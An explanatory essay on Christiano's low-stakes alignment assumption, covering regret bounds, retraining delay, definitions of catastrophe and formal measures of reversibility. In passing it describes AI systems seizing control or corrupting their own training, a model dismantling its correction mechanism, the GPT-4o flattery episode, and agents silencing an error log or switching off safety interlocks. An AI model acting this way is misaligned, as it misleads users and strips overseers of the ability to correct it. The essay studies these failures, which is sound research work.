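# Bounded loss or reversibility: what low-stakes AI alignment requires

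## The low-stakes assumption in AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center, gave roughly that definition in a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. In April 2021, he had proposed working on a simplified version of the problem in which the stakes are low, meaning that any small set of an AI system's decisions matters little. A decision is any single output or action, such as an answer, a line of code or a payment. The system still makes mistakes, but people can find them and train them away before they do much harm.

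The low-stakes assumption sets aside some of the hardest parts of alignment, but what it requires of the world is less clear. It might require that people can undo whatever the system does. Or it might require only that each decision can cause no more than a small loss, whether or not anyone can undo it, and that training keeps working. Christiano's wording supports both readings, and understanding why takes some background on how developers train these systems.

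### Reward, distribution shift, online training and regret

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable weights. They let it act, score what it did, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a 2018 guide whose writer checked it with Christiano, gives a simple example in which the system learns, for each action, to aim for the rating from 1 to 5 that a person would give after seeing it act. In RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, a tutorial on training a coding assistant, the reward depends only on whether the programmer presses Tab to accept the suggested code. Making any other edit, or going ten seconds without pressing Tab, counts as a rejection.

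A reward can be a poor stand-in for what people want. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that this addition weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to roll back the update on 28 April.

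Distribution shift means that the inputs a system receives in use differ from those it received in training. Someone who learned to drive in summer faces the same problem when the roads first ice over. She may be an excellent driver on the roads she has practised on, but that record doesn't show how she will react when the wheels slip.

One remedy is online training, in which developers keep training the system during deployment on the decisions it actually faces. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI model, says it collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current model, turns them into reward signals, adjusts the weights, tests the updated model for regressions and releases it. One round takes about five hours, so users can get a new version several times a day. This is the company's own account, but it gives an idea of how short the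 gap between a mistake and its correction can be.

Regret is the total amount by which a system has done worse, over all its decisions, than a better system would have done in its place. In alignment, the better system is an aligned one. Suppose a commuter moves to a new city, where her best route to work takes 30 minutes. Her first morning takes 45 minutes, her second takes 40, and from the third day on she uses the best route. Her regret is 25 minutes. After 250 working days it is still 25 minutes, an average of six seconds a day. If roadworks close the route in spring, her regret grows for a few more mornings while she finds another. Her early mistakes matter less to the average over time only because no single morning can do her much harm, whereas a fatal crash on the first day would leave no later mornings to bring the average down.

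### What Christiano proposed

Christiano called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care instead about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If that takes five hours, as in Cursor's cycle, people would have to tolerate an afternoon of bad behaviour. In *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of reading notes on the proposal, awestover supposes a delay of one to three months, in which case people would also have to tolerate three months of bad behaviour.

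The condition applies to AI systems taken together. In Christiano's example, all the AI systems in the world must be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or to seize control of resources from humans. If they could do either in an afternoon, the decisions made that afternoon would matter enormously, even if no others that year did.

When the low-stakes condition holds, distribution shift is not a separate problem. Developers don't need to predict which strange situations their system will meet, because they can train on the ones that occur. When the inputs change, the system does badly for a while, its bad decisions go into the training data, and it adapts. Because each bad decision does little harm, the total harm during adaptation is also small. Christiano told Filan that you can get a good outcome by combining a reward function that captures well enough what humans care about,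 decisions that are individually low-stakes, and constant retraining. He conceded that the theorems behind this kind of claim cover simpler learning problems than neural networks, and he relied on heuristic argument and the experiments he knew of to extend the claim to neural networks.

The reward is then the main thing left to get right, and the GPT-4o episode shows why that is still a real problem. OpenAI rolled the model back quickly, three days after release, but it recovered by returning to an earlier version. More training on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would presumably have made the flattery worse, because retraining corrects a system only towards whatever the reward favours. One commenter on Christiano's proposal noticed a related problem. The model no longer has to generalise far from familiar situations to new ones, but the reward does, since someone has to score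 the system's behaviour correctly in each new situation.

The low-stakes assumption was meant to isolate the problem of choosing a reward. Researchers often divide alignment into outer alignment, which is finding an objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment, which is getting a system to pursue that objective, even in situations it has never seen. The division is intuitive but blurry. Rohin Shah, who was then at DeepMind and wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research, noted that it leaves open whether the objective has to reward good behaviour in every possible situation. If the objective only has to do so on the training inputs, it is also unclear what determines the system's behaviour on new ones. Under the low-stakes assumption, the objective must reward the right behaviour on the inputs the system actually meets, because developers keep training it on those inputs.

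The risk of a single disastrous decision belongs to a second problem, which Christiano called handling catastrophes. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a later paper from the Alignment Research Center, describes why this problem is difficult. Developers typically train for average performance, which can leave the probability of rare and very harmful events more or less uncontrolled. A generally safe assistant would still cause a catastrophe if it even once suggested an action that led to large-scale harm. The usual way to estimate that risk is to search for inputs that make the system behave catastrophically, but there are far too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

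Christiano said the split between low-stakes and high-stakes problems was approximate, and it oddly puts slow disasters on the low-stakes side. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still wreck that world if humans could not understand the pieces. awestover therefore doubts that the high-stakes problem is simply the harder of the two, since people working on it look for single terrible actions and set aside harm that builds up over many small steps.

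Shah wrote that he did not expect the low-stakes assumption to hold in practice; the hope was that solving the easier problem would help with the full one. He liked that the assumption concerns the environment and not the AI. He compared it with an alternative simplification, which assumes that the AI system is trying to maximise the true reward. That is an assumption about the thing researchers are supposed to build, and a careless researcher can use it to assume away most of the difficulty. Similarly, an engineer may fairly assume that no lorry over ten tonnes will use her bridge, but if she assumes that the bridge will stand, she skips the problem she is supposed to solve.

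Christiano agreed, and added that the assumption does not cover a training method that itself creates high stakes. He also admitted that his formal definition leaves a loophole. How much a decision matters depends partly on how people train the system, so a researcher could still cheat a little. This loophole is larger than it looks, because whether a mistake does little harm depends on what happens after it, including whether anyone notices and corrects it. That depends on the people and their training process as much as on the outside world.

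### Permanent, or only large?

In his informal description, Christiano considered AI systems that try to seize control. He wrote that people keep collecting data and retraining, and that the systems' behaviour changes before anything "irreversibly bad" happens. A reader of this description alone would conclude that the stakes are low as long as people can undo what happens.

His formal definition instead limits how much any one decision can change the expected value of the future, assuming the system behaves well afterwards, and counts how many decisions pass before retraining can take effect. It doesn't mention reversibility. Permanence matters only because harm that never stops tends to increase the total loss, which he measured over the whole future. A change that people later reverse completely can therefore cause a large loss while it lasts, even though some permanent changes cause almost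 none.

In notes on this definition, awestover found it "a bit subtle" and wondered why Christiano had not simply counted the harm that each action does. awestover also considered a disaster that needs a hundred preconditions, where meeting any one of them is harmless in itself but meeting all of them is catastrophic. The notes leave open whether each step should already count as harmful, whether the case belongs with the high-stakes problem, or whether it is something else. Asking whether the steps are reversible doesn't quickly settle the question either, since each of the first ninety-nine might be easy to reverse, but nobody would have a reason to reverse it.

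Christiano's definitions of catastrophe are inconsistent in the same way. In 2016 he defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are "not willing to let it happen even a single time". His example was a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In the learning problem he built around this idea, a judge, who is a human or a human with AI help, reviews records of what the system observed and did. The judge marks a record as catastrophic if the system made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation it could reasonably have been expected to handle. Developers may show the judge as many invented records as they like during training, but the system fails outright if real use produces a single catastrophic record. This definition depends on what people refuse to accept, whether or not the damage is permanent.

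Two years later, in the 2018 discussion of his research agenda, he used a different test, defining catastrophic failure as "a failure that we can never recover from", even if it happens in the laboratory. He had in mind a model that responds to unfamiliar inputs by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. He hoped a model could stay well clear of such actions and be conservative about anything "irreversibly destructive".

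The pedestrian example shows that the two definitions differ. If the car kills her, nobody can undo it, and in 2016 Christiano counted this as a catastrophe. Yet the manufacturer can recall the cars and retrain the model, and life in the town continues. The context suggests that "we" in the 2018 wording means the people who oversee AI systems. If so, they recover, and her death is not a catastrophe in that sense. If "we" includes the pedestrian, her death is a catastrophe, but so are many smaller harms that people never fully recover from.

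*Paul's research agenda FAQ* does not settle whether "low-stakes" means that losses are bounded or that they are reversible. It raises the question of how bad it is for an AI system to get the minutiae of human values wrong if it causes no major catastrophe, and gives nuclear war as the example. The harm from nuclear war is both enormous and permanent, so it is high-stakes under either definition. The same is true of an AI system taking over the world, which is probably why the ambiguity did little harm to the original argument. In 2021, Christiano wrote that he knew how to define the low-stakes part but did not quite know how to formulate catastrophes. The choice of definition matters when someone has to decide whether an ordinary system doing ordinary work meets the assumption.

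### Four ordinary mistakes

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, deletes a spreadsheet while tidying a folder. The owner can restore the spreadsheet from the previous night's backup in ten minutes, but she loses that time and any edits she made since the backup.

A household robot drops a cup. Nobody can unbreak it. The cost is a few dollars and some sweeping.

An office assistant emails a patient's medical record to forty strangers. The clinic can ask them to delete it, but no one can undo the leak because the clinic cannot make them forget what they have read. The harm is hard to estimate. There may be none if nobody opens the attachment, or the patient may lose her job if one of the recipients is her employer.

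A coding agent turns off a program's error log to get rid of a noisy warning. Anyone can undo this in a few seconds by changing one line, and it does no immediate harm because the program runs exactly as before. The later harm depends on which errors occur while the log is off and how long people see an empty log and assume there are no errors.

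## Limiting the loss from each decision

Whether mistakes like these are low-stakes depends on how large each one is. Christiano's formal definition provides a measure of that size, and he used it to argue for a limit on the total loss.

### What one decision can cost

Suppose an AI system makes T decisions, one after another. Uₜ(y) is the utility people can expect if they make the system output y at decision t and it is aligned at every later decision. Utility measures how good the whole future is by people's own standards. The examples here measure it in dollars.

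If the robot lets go of the cup instead of putting it on the shelf, the household's expected utility from then on is about $5 lower, to cover a new cup and the sweeping. That $5 is the lasting loss from the decision. It includes any later harm that good behaviour can't prevent, such as a cut foot from a splinter nobody found, so it can be larger than the immediate loss in the kitchen. It excludes the other cups that a clumsy robot will go on to drop, because those losses belong to later decisions and would otherwise be counted twice.

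The loss bound, ρ, is the largest possible difference between Uₜ(y) and Uₜ(y′) for any two outputs at any decision. If the worst thing the robot can do with a single movement costs $10 more than the best thing, ρ is $10. Developers can train the system on everything up to decision t in time for decision t + k, where k is the retraining delay. When k is 1, the system learns from every decision before it makes the next.

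Christiano's low-stakes goal is to come within O(ρk√T) of the utility that an aligned system would have produced. The O allows for a constant multiplier that doesn't depend on ρ, k or T. The product ρk is the most damage the system can do before retraining takes effect, and Christiano noted that the goal is only meaningful when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. If T, the number of decisions, grows a hundredfold, the permitted shortfall grows only tenfold, so the permitted shortfall per decision falls towards zero as T increases.

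### Splitting the total into single losses

Regret is a shortfall, so it should be positive. Christiano's post at one point subtracts the aligned system's utility from the actual utility, which makes regret negative, but the sign doesn't affect the argument.

Let V(t) be the utility people can expect after the system's first t decisions if all the remaining ones are aligned. V(0) is then the utility with aligned decisions throughout, and V(T) is the utility with the system's own decisions throughout:

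regret = V(0) − V(T)

To get from V(0) to V(T), replace the aligned decisions with the system's own, one at a time. The changes along the way add up to the whole fall, because every value in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

regret = (V(0) − V(1)) + (V(1) − V(2)) + … + (V(T − 1) − V(T))

Each bracketed term is the lasting loss from one decision. V(t − 1) is the expected value if an aligned output comes next, so it equals Uₜ(aₜ), where aₜ is the output an aligned system would give. V(t) is the expected value if the system's own output yₜ comes next and aligned ones follow, so it equals Uₜ(yₜ). The difference, Uₜ(aₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ), can't exceed ρ. Because these are expected values, the equalities hold on average but not in every run.

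For example, suppose an office assistant handles three invoices, and the firm would expect to end the week $100 ahead if every decision were aligned. The assistant pays the first invoice twice, and the bank charges $6 to recall the duplicate, which lowers the expected result to $94. It handles the second invoice correctly. It pays the third a day late and loses a $2 discount, so the firm ends up $92 ahead. The regret is $8 ($6 + $0 + $2). Now suppose the first mistake also left a wrong entry in the supplier's record, which even a perfect assistant would have to spend $3 correcting on Friday. That $3 counts toward the first decision, making its lasting loss $9.

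Since each of the T decisions loses at most ρ, regret can't exceed ρT. With a million decisions and a ρ of $10, a system that never learns may lose the full $10 million.

### Why the sum grows slowly

The system can do better by using each loss to adjust its weights. In online gradient descent, the system calculates after each decision which direction of change in its weights would have reduced the loss fastest, then adjusts them slightly in that direction.

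This works reliably when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, because the slope at any point then shows which side the bottom is on. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves that the regret, measured against the best single setting in hindsight, is then at most (3/2)GD√T, where D is the greatest distance between any two settings the learner may choose and G is the steepest slope the loss can have. The result holds even if each loss is completely different from the ones before it, which is why Christiano could set distribution shift aside.

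The square root comes from a trade-off in choosing the step size. Suppose the learner always moves by a fixed step size, η, times the slope. It starts at most D away from the best setting, and whenever it does worse than that setting, the slope directs it back towards the setting. It can only get so much closer, which limits one part of the regret to D²/(2η). The other part comes from overshooting, which adds at most ηG²/2 at each step, or ηG²T/2 in all. Larger steps reduce the first part but increase the second. The total is smallest when η = D/(G√T), where the two parts are equal and sum to GD√T. The textbook's version shortens its steps over time so that the learner doesn't need to know T in advance, which adds the extra half to the bound.

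Christiano's bound has ρ where the theorem has GD, but the two aren't the same. A loss can't vary by more than GD over the allowed settings, and it can vary by much less if it is flat in most places and very steep in a few. The constant hidden in the O has to be large enough to make up for this difference.

*Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives √T as the best achievable growth rate of regret for convex losses in general, though regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T if the losses curve upwards strongly enough. If the system learns immediately after each decision and the hidden constant is 1, a million decisions with a ρ of $10 lead to a regret of at most $10,000, or a cent per decision.

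### What the result takes for granted

The bound depends on the accuracy of the loss estimates. Christiano assumed a training signal whose average equals the true expected value of Uₜ(y), so the signal may be noisy but not biased. He admitted that nobody can compute these values, because the best decision may depend on facts that people learn only years later. He settled for the weaker aim of doing as well as an aligned system, judged by what people could expect at the time.

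The system also needs information about choices it didn't make. An assistant that sends a blunt email learns how the client reacted, but not how he would have reacted to a polite one. Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control* points out that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions, it can't always learn about the alternatives. When it can't, regret is in general linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to T, so the average loss never falls. Christiano assumed that the system sometimes acts at random to explore, and a small ρ makes these experiments tolerable.

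Even with convex losses, poor feedback weakens the guarantee. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) studies learners that observe only the size of their loss, not its slope. Leaving delay aside, the guaranteed bound grows as T to the power ¾, where T is the number of decisions. For a million decisions, that is about 32 times √T. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of settings the learner can adjust, and a large neural network has billions of them. A particular system may do far better than this general bound, but √T growth can't be assumed.

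Some errors may survive training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might one day argue that an AI research agent is safe inside the company that built it. Under the proposal, two AI systems debate whether an answer is true, a human or a simulated human judges the debate, and training rewards the winner. The paper allows for a fraction ε′ of decisions that stay wrong even after training has succeeded, and the bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T). If ε′ is 1 per cent, the new term comes to $100,000 over the same million decisions, or ten cents per decision, and that average doesn't fall however long the system runs.

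Retraining also has to keep working. Uₜ(y) is defined as if behaviour after decision t will be good, even if decision t switches off the training, so ρ doesn't include damage to the training process. That damage has to be counted in k.

Finally, training must be able to find an aligned system of about the same ability. The theorem guarantees steady progress towards the best setting when losses are convex, but those of neural networks are not. They have many dips, and a learner that always moves downhill can settle in a shallow one.

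Christiano's main answer was that poor optimisation handicaps aligned and unaligned systems alike. If gradient descent can't find the best settings, the fair comparison is with the best system that training can reach. He added that any satisfactory approach to alignment must already explain why an aligned system is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. This explanation, he said, is most of what a regret bound needs. He said he would revise his view if experiments contradicted it.

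This is a reasonable argument for expecting some bound, but it doesn't establish how fast the average loss falls. The convex theorem does, whereas "not much harder to find" could mean another thousand mistakes or another million. No one has clearly supplied the explanation that Christiano wanted to borrow, either. Four years later, Buhl and colleagues had only weak evidence, from much simpler games, that training could reach honest play in their debate game within a realistic time. The 2026 results of Qiu and Ryabchenko and their colleagues still assume convex losses with bounded slopes.

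A smaller mismatch is that the theorem compares the learner with one fixed setting, while Christiano wanted to compare the system at each moment with an aligned system that was equally capable at that moment. Capability changes during training, so his comparison would change too. He thought similar methods would cover a comparison that changes over time. If they didn't, he would accept a comparison with the most capable aligned system at the end of training, though he expected that to be somewhat harder.

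### Delay and parallel copies

With a delay, the system can go on making the same mistake until the retrained version arrives. If T is still 1,000,000, ρ is still $10 and the hidden constant is still 1, then with a k of 100 Christiano's bound is 10 × 100 × 1,000, or $1 million. That is a tenth of the worst case and averages $1 per decision. A firm that earns $50 from each decision can absorb that loss, but one that earns 50 cents would be better off without the system. If k is 1,000, the bound is $10 million, the same as the worst case, so it gives no information. The bound is useful only when k is less than √T.

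k has to count the decisions of every copy of an agent, because the copies share the same weights and none of them benefits from the first copy's mistake until developers change those weights. With a five-hour update cycle like Cursor's, an agent that makes one decision every three minutes makes 100 decisions before an update. Ten copies running side by side make 1,000 in the same cycle.

Research on delayed feedback counts delay in the same way. Ryabchenko and colleagues define it as the number of predictions a system makes between one prediction and the feedback on it. Their example is a recommendation system that serves many users at once and receives data on clicks and purchases only after each user's session ends. *Slow Learners are Fast* (Langford, Smola and Zinkevich, 2009) describes the same effect inside a computer, where n processors take turns updating one shared set of parameters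 and each update arrives n − 1 steps late. Buhl and colleagues add that developers need an effective process for updating all the copies, since a copy that misses an update keeps behaving as it did before.

Ten copies also make ten times as many decisions over the same period, which raises T as well as k. Christiano's bound then grows by a factor of about 32, while the worst case grows only tenfold. So although the bound becomes reassuring at large T, a developer can't make it reassuring sooner by running more copies.

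However, the bound is looser than it has to be. Weinberger and Ordentlich found a better method for a fixed delay in 2002, in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*. It uses k separate learners in rotation. With k = 3, the first learner handles decisions 1, 4, 7 and so on, and by the time its next turn comes it has the feedback from its last one. No learner ever experiences a delay. Each faces T/k decisions, so its regret is about ρ√(T/k), and k of them together have a regret of

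k × ρ√(T/k) = ρ√(kT)

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) explains why no learner can do better in the worst case, even if the feedback shows the loss from every alternative. If the situation changes only once every k decisions, each block of k decisions is over by the time the learner receives feedback on the first. The learner has in effect made T/k decisions, each with k times as much at stake, and the same calculation gives ρ√(kT) again.

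| Retraining delay, k | Christiano's bound, ρk√T | Tighter bound, ρ√(kT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 1,000 | $10 million | about $316,000 |
| 10,000 | $100 million | $1 million |

The worst case is $10 million in every row. The tighter bound stays below it as long as k is less than T, so a delay of a thousand decisions no longer invalidates the argument. Adding copies is also less of a problem, because if ten copies multiply both k and T by ten, the tighter bound and the worst case both grow tenfold.

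Langford and colleagues showed that a single learner can get the same rate by taking smaller steps, which avoids training a thousand separate neural networks on a thousandth of the data each. If the step size doesn't depend on the delay, their regret bound contains a term that grows as the delay times √T, which is the form of Christiano's bound. The learner overshoots because it takes many steps in the same direction before it receives feedback on the first. If the steps shrink with the square root of the delay, the bound becomes a constant times √(kT), provided that T is at least the square of the delay. This proof also needs convex losses, so the bound isn't guaranteed for neural networks, though it suggests how to train them.

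The delays needn't all be equal, because the bound that Qiu and colleagues match for convex losses depends on the total delay across all decisions. If feedback on one decision in a million arrives 100,000 decisions late and the rest arrives immediately, the bound rises by about 5 per cent. A few slow reviews therefore raise the bound only slightly, as long as most feedback arrives quickly.

The effect of delay also depends on how the inputs change. Joulani and colleagues found that delay multiplies regret when the inputs can change in any way, but only adds to it when they are independent draws from a fixed source. With k at 1,000 and the constants again at 1, the added amount would be about $10,000, for a total of $20,000. But a developer who can count on a fixed source has no distribution shift to worry about.

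Real inputs fall in between. Langford and colleagues noted that emails and search terms cluster around holidays, political events and times of day, so a learner with delayed updates can process many similar cases in a row before it adjusts to the first. They suggested shuffling the examples before training, though this lengthens the delay.

The tighter bound also helps with deciding what counts as one decision, which Buhl and colleagues leave open for an agent working by itself in a data centre. Suppose developers count each sentence of a ten-sentence email, rather than the whole email, as one decision. T and k both rise tenfold and, if the possible harm divides evenly among the sentences, ρ falls to a tenth. Christiano's formula then gives a bound about three times as large for the same emails, while ρ√(kT) doesn't change. But harm often doesn't divide evenly. If an email leaks a patient's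 record, the sentence that contains the diagnosis may cause nearly all the harm.

### Permanence is not in the proof

The derivation depends only on how far expected utility falls, not on how long the fall lasts or whether anyone can reverse it. The broken cup will stay broken, but it costs $5, which is well within a ρ of $10. If the robot breaks one cup a day for its first hundred days and none afterwards, a hundred cups are permanently lost, and the regret is $500 on day 100 and still $500 after ten years.

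Whether people can repair the damage still affects ρ. An easy repair keeps the loss small, because Uₜ(y) assumes that the system behaves well afterwards and would help with the repair if that were worthwhile. But two decisions with the same lasting loss count equally in the regret, even if only one of them is permanent.

### A disaster with a hundred preconditions

The definition also settles awestover's case of the hundred preconditions. For example, a chemical plant might explode only if a hundred safeguards are off at once, and a maintenance agent might switch them off one at a time. The explosion would cost $1 billion.

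After the agent switches off the first safeguard, an aligned system would leave the other ninety-nine on and the plant would be fine, so the lasting loss is zero. The lasting loss stays at zero through the ninety-ninth safeguard. When the agent switches off the hundredth, the plant explodes, and good behaviour afterwards can't undo the damage. The last decision causes the whole $1 billion loss, so ρ is at least $1 billion and the situation is high-stakes by Christiano's definition.

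By contrast, his slow disaster in thousands of tiny pieces is low-stakes. Each piece causes its own small lasting loss, so ρ is small. If the system becomes aligned halfway through, people keep the half that is left.

ρ has to cover every situation the system might reach, including those created by its own earlier mistakes, so a developer could easily misjudge the plant. On the agent's first day, with every safeguard on, no single action can cause an explosion, and an inspector who measured the possible loss from each action would find almost nothing. The action that was harmless that day costs $1 billion once the other ninety-nine safeguards are off.

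Fast retraining doesn't help either. Even with k = 1, the first ninety-nine decisions cause no lasting loss, so a reward that matches Uₜ(y) exactly gives the agent no reason to stop until the explosion has happened.

A real plant would probably give some warning. Suppose it takes a week to switch a safeguard back on, and lightning has a 5 per cent chance of knocking out the last one during that week. Leaving only one safeguard on therefore has an expected cost of $50 million, most of which falls on the ninety-ninth decision. The last decision costs the remaining $950 million, so the total is still $1 billion. Such accidents move some of the loss to earlier decisions, where training can act on it, but ρ remains very large.

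awestover suggested counting each precondition as harmful in itself. If developers charge the agent $10 million for each safeguard it switches off, the largest single loss falls to $10 million and training has something to correct from the first day. They would also have to refund the charge when the agent switches the safeguard back on, or it would refuse to replace a worn valve. This might work well at a plant with a list of its safeguards. It requires someone to know the hundred preconditions in advance, though, which is the kind of foresight that the low-stakes setting was meant to make unnecessary.

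Buhl and colleagues count bad actions instead. They define Z as the smallest number of individually bad actions that could lead to an unacceptable outcome. They assume the worst about every error the agent makes, including that the errors are coordinated, and try to show that it can't make Z of them in one session. In their example, the agent works for a fixed session, such as 12 hours, in an offline data centre that is then reset. Suppose Z is 100 and the agent makes 5,000 decisions in a session. The expected number of errors is five if it gets 0.1 per cent of its decisions wrong, which is far below Z, but reaches 100 if it gets 2 per cent wrong.

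Without the reset, even five errors per session would add up to 100 after twenty sessions. The count also depends on someone recognising each action as an error, and switching off one safeguard out of a hundred may look like routine maintenance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their debates might miss errors that are only harmful in combination, and they were still working on a way to catch them.

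## What it means for an action to be reversible

A developer who relies on the loss bound at the chemical plant has to know a lot about the plant. A rule against irreversible actions seems simpler. The agent could switch safeguards off and on again, but it would have to leave the last one on, because nobody can undo an explosion. The rule works only if people agree on what "undo" means, and they use the word in at least four ways.

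### Four ways to undo something

The most demanding standard of reversibility is that undoing an action restores the exact earlier state. When the programmer turns the error log back on, the file matches the old one character for character.

Less strictly, people can restore function. A new cup holds coffee as well as the broken one did.

They can also restore value to the people affected, leaving them as well off as before by their own standards. If the cup came from the owner's grandmother, a new one restores its function but not its value to the owner. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, make a similar point about the Eiffel Tower, which people who value the original for itself could still regard as lost even if someone rebuilt it. They also distinguish substitutes from compensation. A loaf of bread may compensate someone for losing a glass of water, but she will still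 be thirsty. By the same reasoning, paying someone for a loss doesn't undo it.

Or people can just stop further harm, as the clinic can by deleting the leaked record from the inboxes of everyone who hasn't opened it yet.

Any definition of "reversible" needs a time limit. An office that keeps its backups for thirty days can restore a deleted spreadsheet on day 29 but not on day 31. The definition also needs a cost limit. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) treats reversibility as a matter of degree. People can often return developed land to its original condition, and can even restore lost forests, but sometimes only at a prohibitive price.

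For an action to be reversible, someone also has to be able to reverse it. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't recover on its own. A mechanic with spare parts might be able to repair it. The same difficulty arises with death. Some medical definitions rest on an irreversible loss of brain function, and Cole, in *The reversibility of death*, objects that "irreversible" is ambiguous there. Egonsson (2009), in *Death and irreversibility*, notes that the possibility of reversal always depends on circumstances. A heart that stops may start again in a cardiac ward but probably won't on a mountain path.

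Pols and Romijn define irreversibility relative to a particular party. A change is irreversible for a party if its effects will probably last for that party's lifetime, the party can't get the means to undo them, and the change destroys something the party has reason to regard as irreplaceable. The definition also covers lasting creations, such as nuclear waste. Their main case is Tanzania, whose government has leased land to foreign investors for 99 years. The country can expect to get the land back, but not within the lifetimes of the farmers who used it.

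A lifetime is too long a limit for AI systems, though. If an agent locked a 30-year-old out of her savings for twenty years, its action would still count as reversible. Developers who rely on retraining would want a limit of hours or days.

### Why nothing is reversible if taken strictly

A critic could reply that no limit helps, because nobody can undo anything. Sunstein describes Jones, who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can't get the afternoon back. Divorce ends a marriage, but the couple will still have been married. The owner of the spreadsheet never recovers the ten minutes she spent restoring it. Every action is irreversible if it is described narrowly enough, and so is doing nothing.

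Pols and Romijn also warn against the opposite extreme. Given unlimited time, energy and resources, people could in principle undo the effects of any change, so nothing would be irreversible. Neither extreme distinguishes a deleted file with a backup from one without.

Whether an action is reversible depends on which differences from the earlier state matter. When someone restores a spreadsheet, for example, the numbers and formulas must match, but the date on the file may differ. An action is reversible if a particular party can restore the earlier state, or one just as good, within a stated time and at a stated cost.

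Applying this standard requires someone to judge what matters, for example that the formulas do and the date doesn't. Only the owner of the grandmother's cup can say whether anything else would be as good, and Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, accepts that outsiders may never know whether a repair is enough.

### Getting back to where the agent started

Computer scientists have defined reversibility in a way that a program can calculate. They describe the world as a set of states, such as the possible positions of a robot and the objects around it, and each action as a move from one state to another. A change is reversible if some sequence of actions leads back to the earlier state.

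Many methods for teaching robots by trial and error assumed that a robot could get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel observed that most physical robots would break before they had explored much. They proposed a weaker requirement, that a robot must be able to return to its home state with a probability of at least δ whenever somebody recalls it. If δ is 0.98, a learning helicopter should land safely in 98 of 100 flights, no matter when its operator ends them. The designer can also add a deadline for the return.

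Reversibility depends on whether the agent can find a way back, not just on whether one exists. Suppose two tunnels lead out of a cave, only one reaches the surface, and a caver has air for one attempt. If she doesn't know which tunnel it is, her chance of getting home is 50 per cent, even though a way out exists. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return plan that works with probability δ given what the robot knows.

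They tested the method in a simulation of a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. Without a safety requirement, it soon got stuck in one and scored 3,214 on the researchers' measure of how much it learned about the terrain. With δ at 0.98 it scored 7,680, and at 0.70 it scored 35,975. At 1.0, it couldn't explore usefully. Requiring the rover to keep a way back helped it learn, but a very strict requirement prevented most of the learning that a looser one allowed.

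Moldovan and Abbeel also proved that deciding whether any sufficiently safe plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. They used a stricter condition that a computer can check, but it rules out some safe plans. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation, again for a rover on an unknown map.

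### Penalties for closing off options

A robot that can get home may still have broken everything on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a general penalty that would discourage such damage without a list of everything the agent must not break. They first defined how reachable a state y is from a state x:

R(x; y) = the largest expected value of γᴺ that any plan achieves

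N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a number no greater than 1. If γ is 1, R is the best chance of ever reaching y. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90, so slow returns count for less.

The obvious penalty is 1 − R(x; b), where x is the current state and b is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a simple game on a board of squares, where a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still push it back. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses a point for each move. The researchers scaled the results so that the longer path scored 1 and the shortest path scored 0.

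The penalty failed completely, scoring 0. When the agent pushes the box back from the right, it ends up on the other side of the box, so the exact earlier state is lost whichever way it pushes. The penalty was therefore at its maximum on both paths, and the agent took the shorter one. Jones's lost afternoon presents the same problem, because all actions look equally irreversible under a strict enough standard of sameness. For the same reason, the penalty is as large for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

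The researchers then tried relative reachability, which takes in every state instead of only the baseline:

penalty = the average, over all states s, of max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

The penalty measures how much harder each state has become to reach than if the agent had done nothing. States that became easier to reach count as zero. A box in the corner puts many more states out of reach than a box on the right. With this penalty, the agent took the longer path and scored close to 1.

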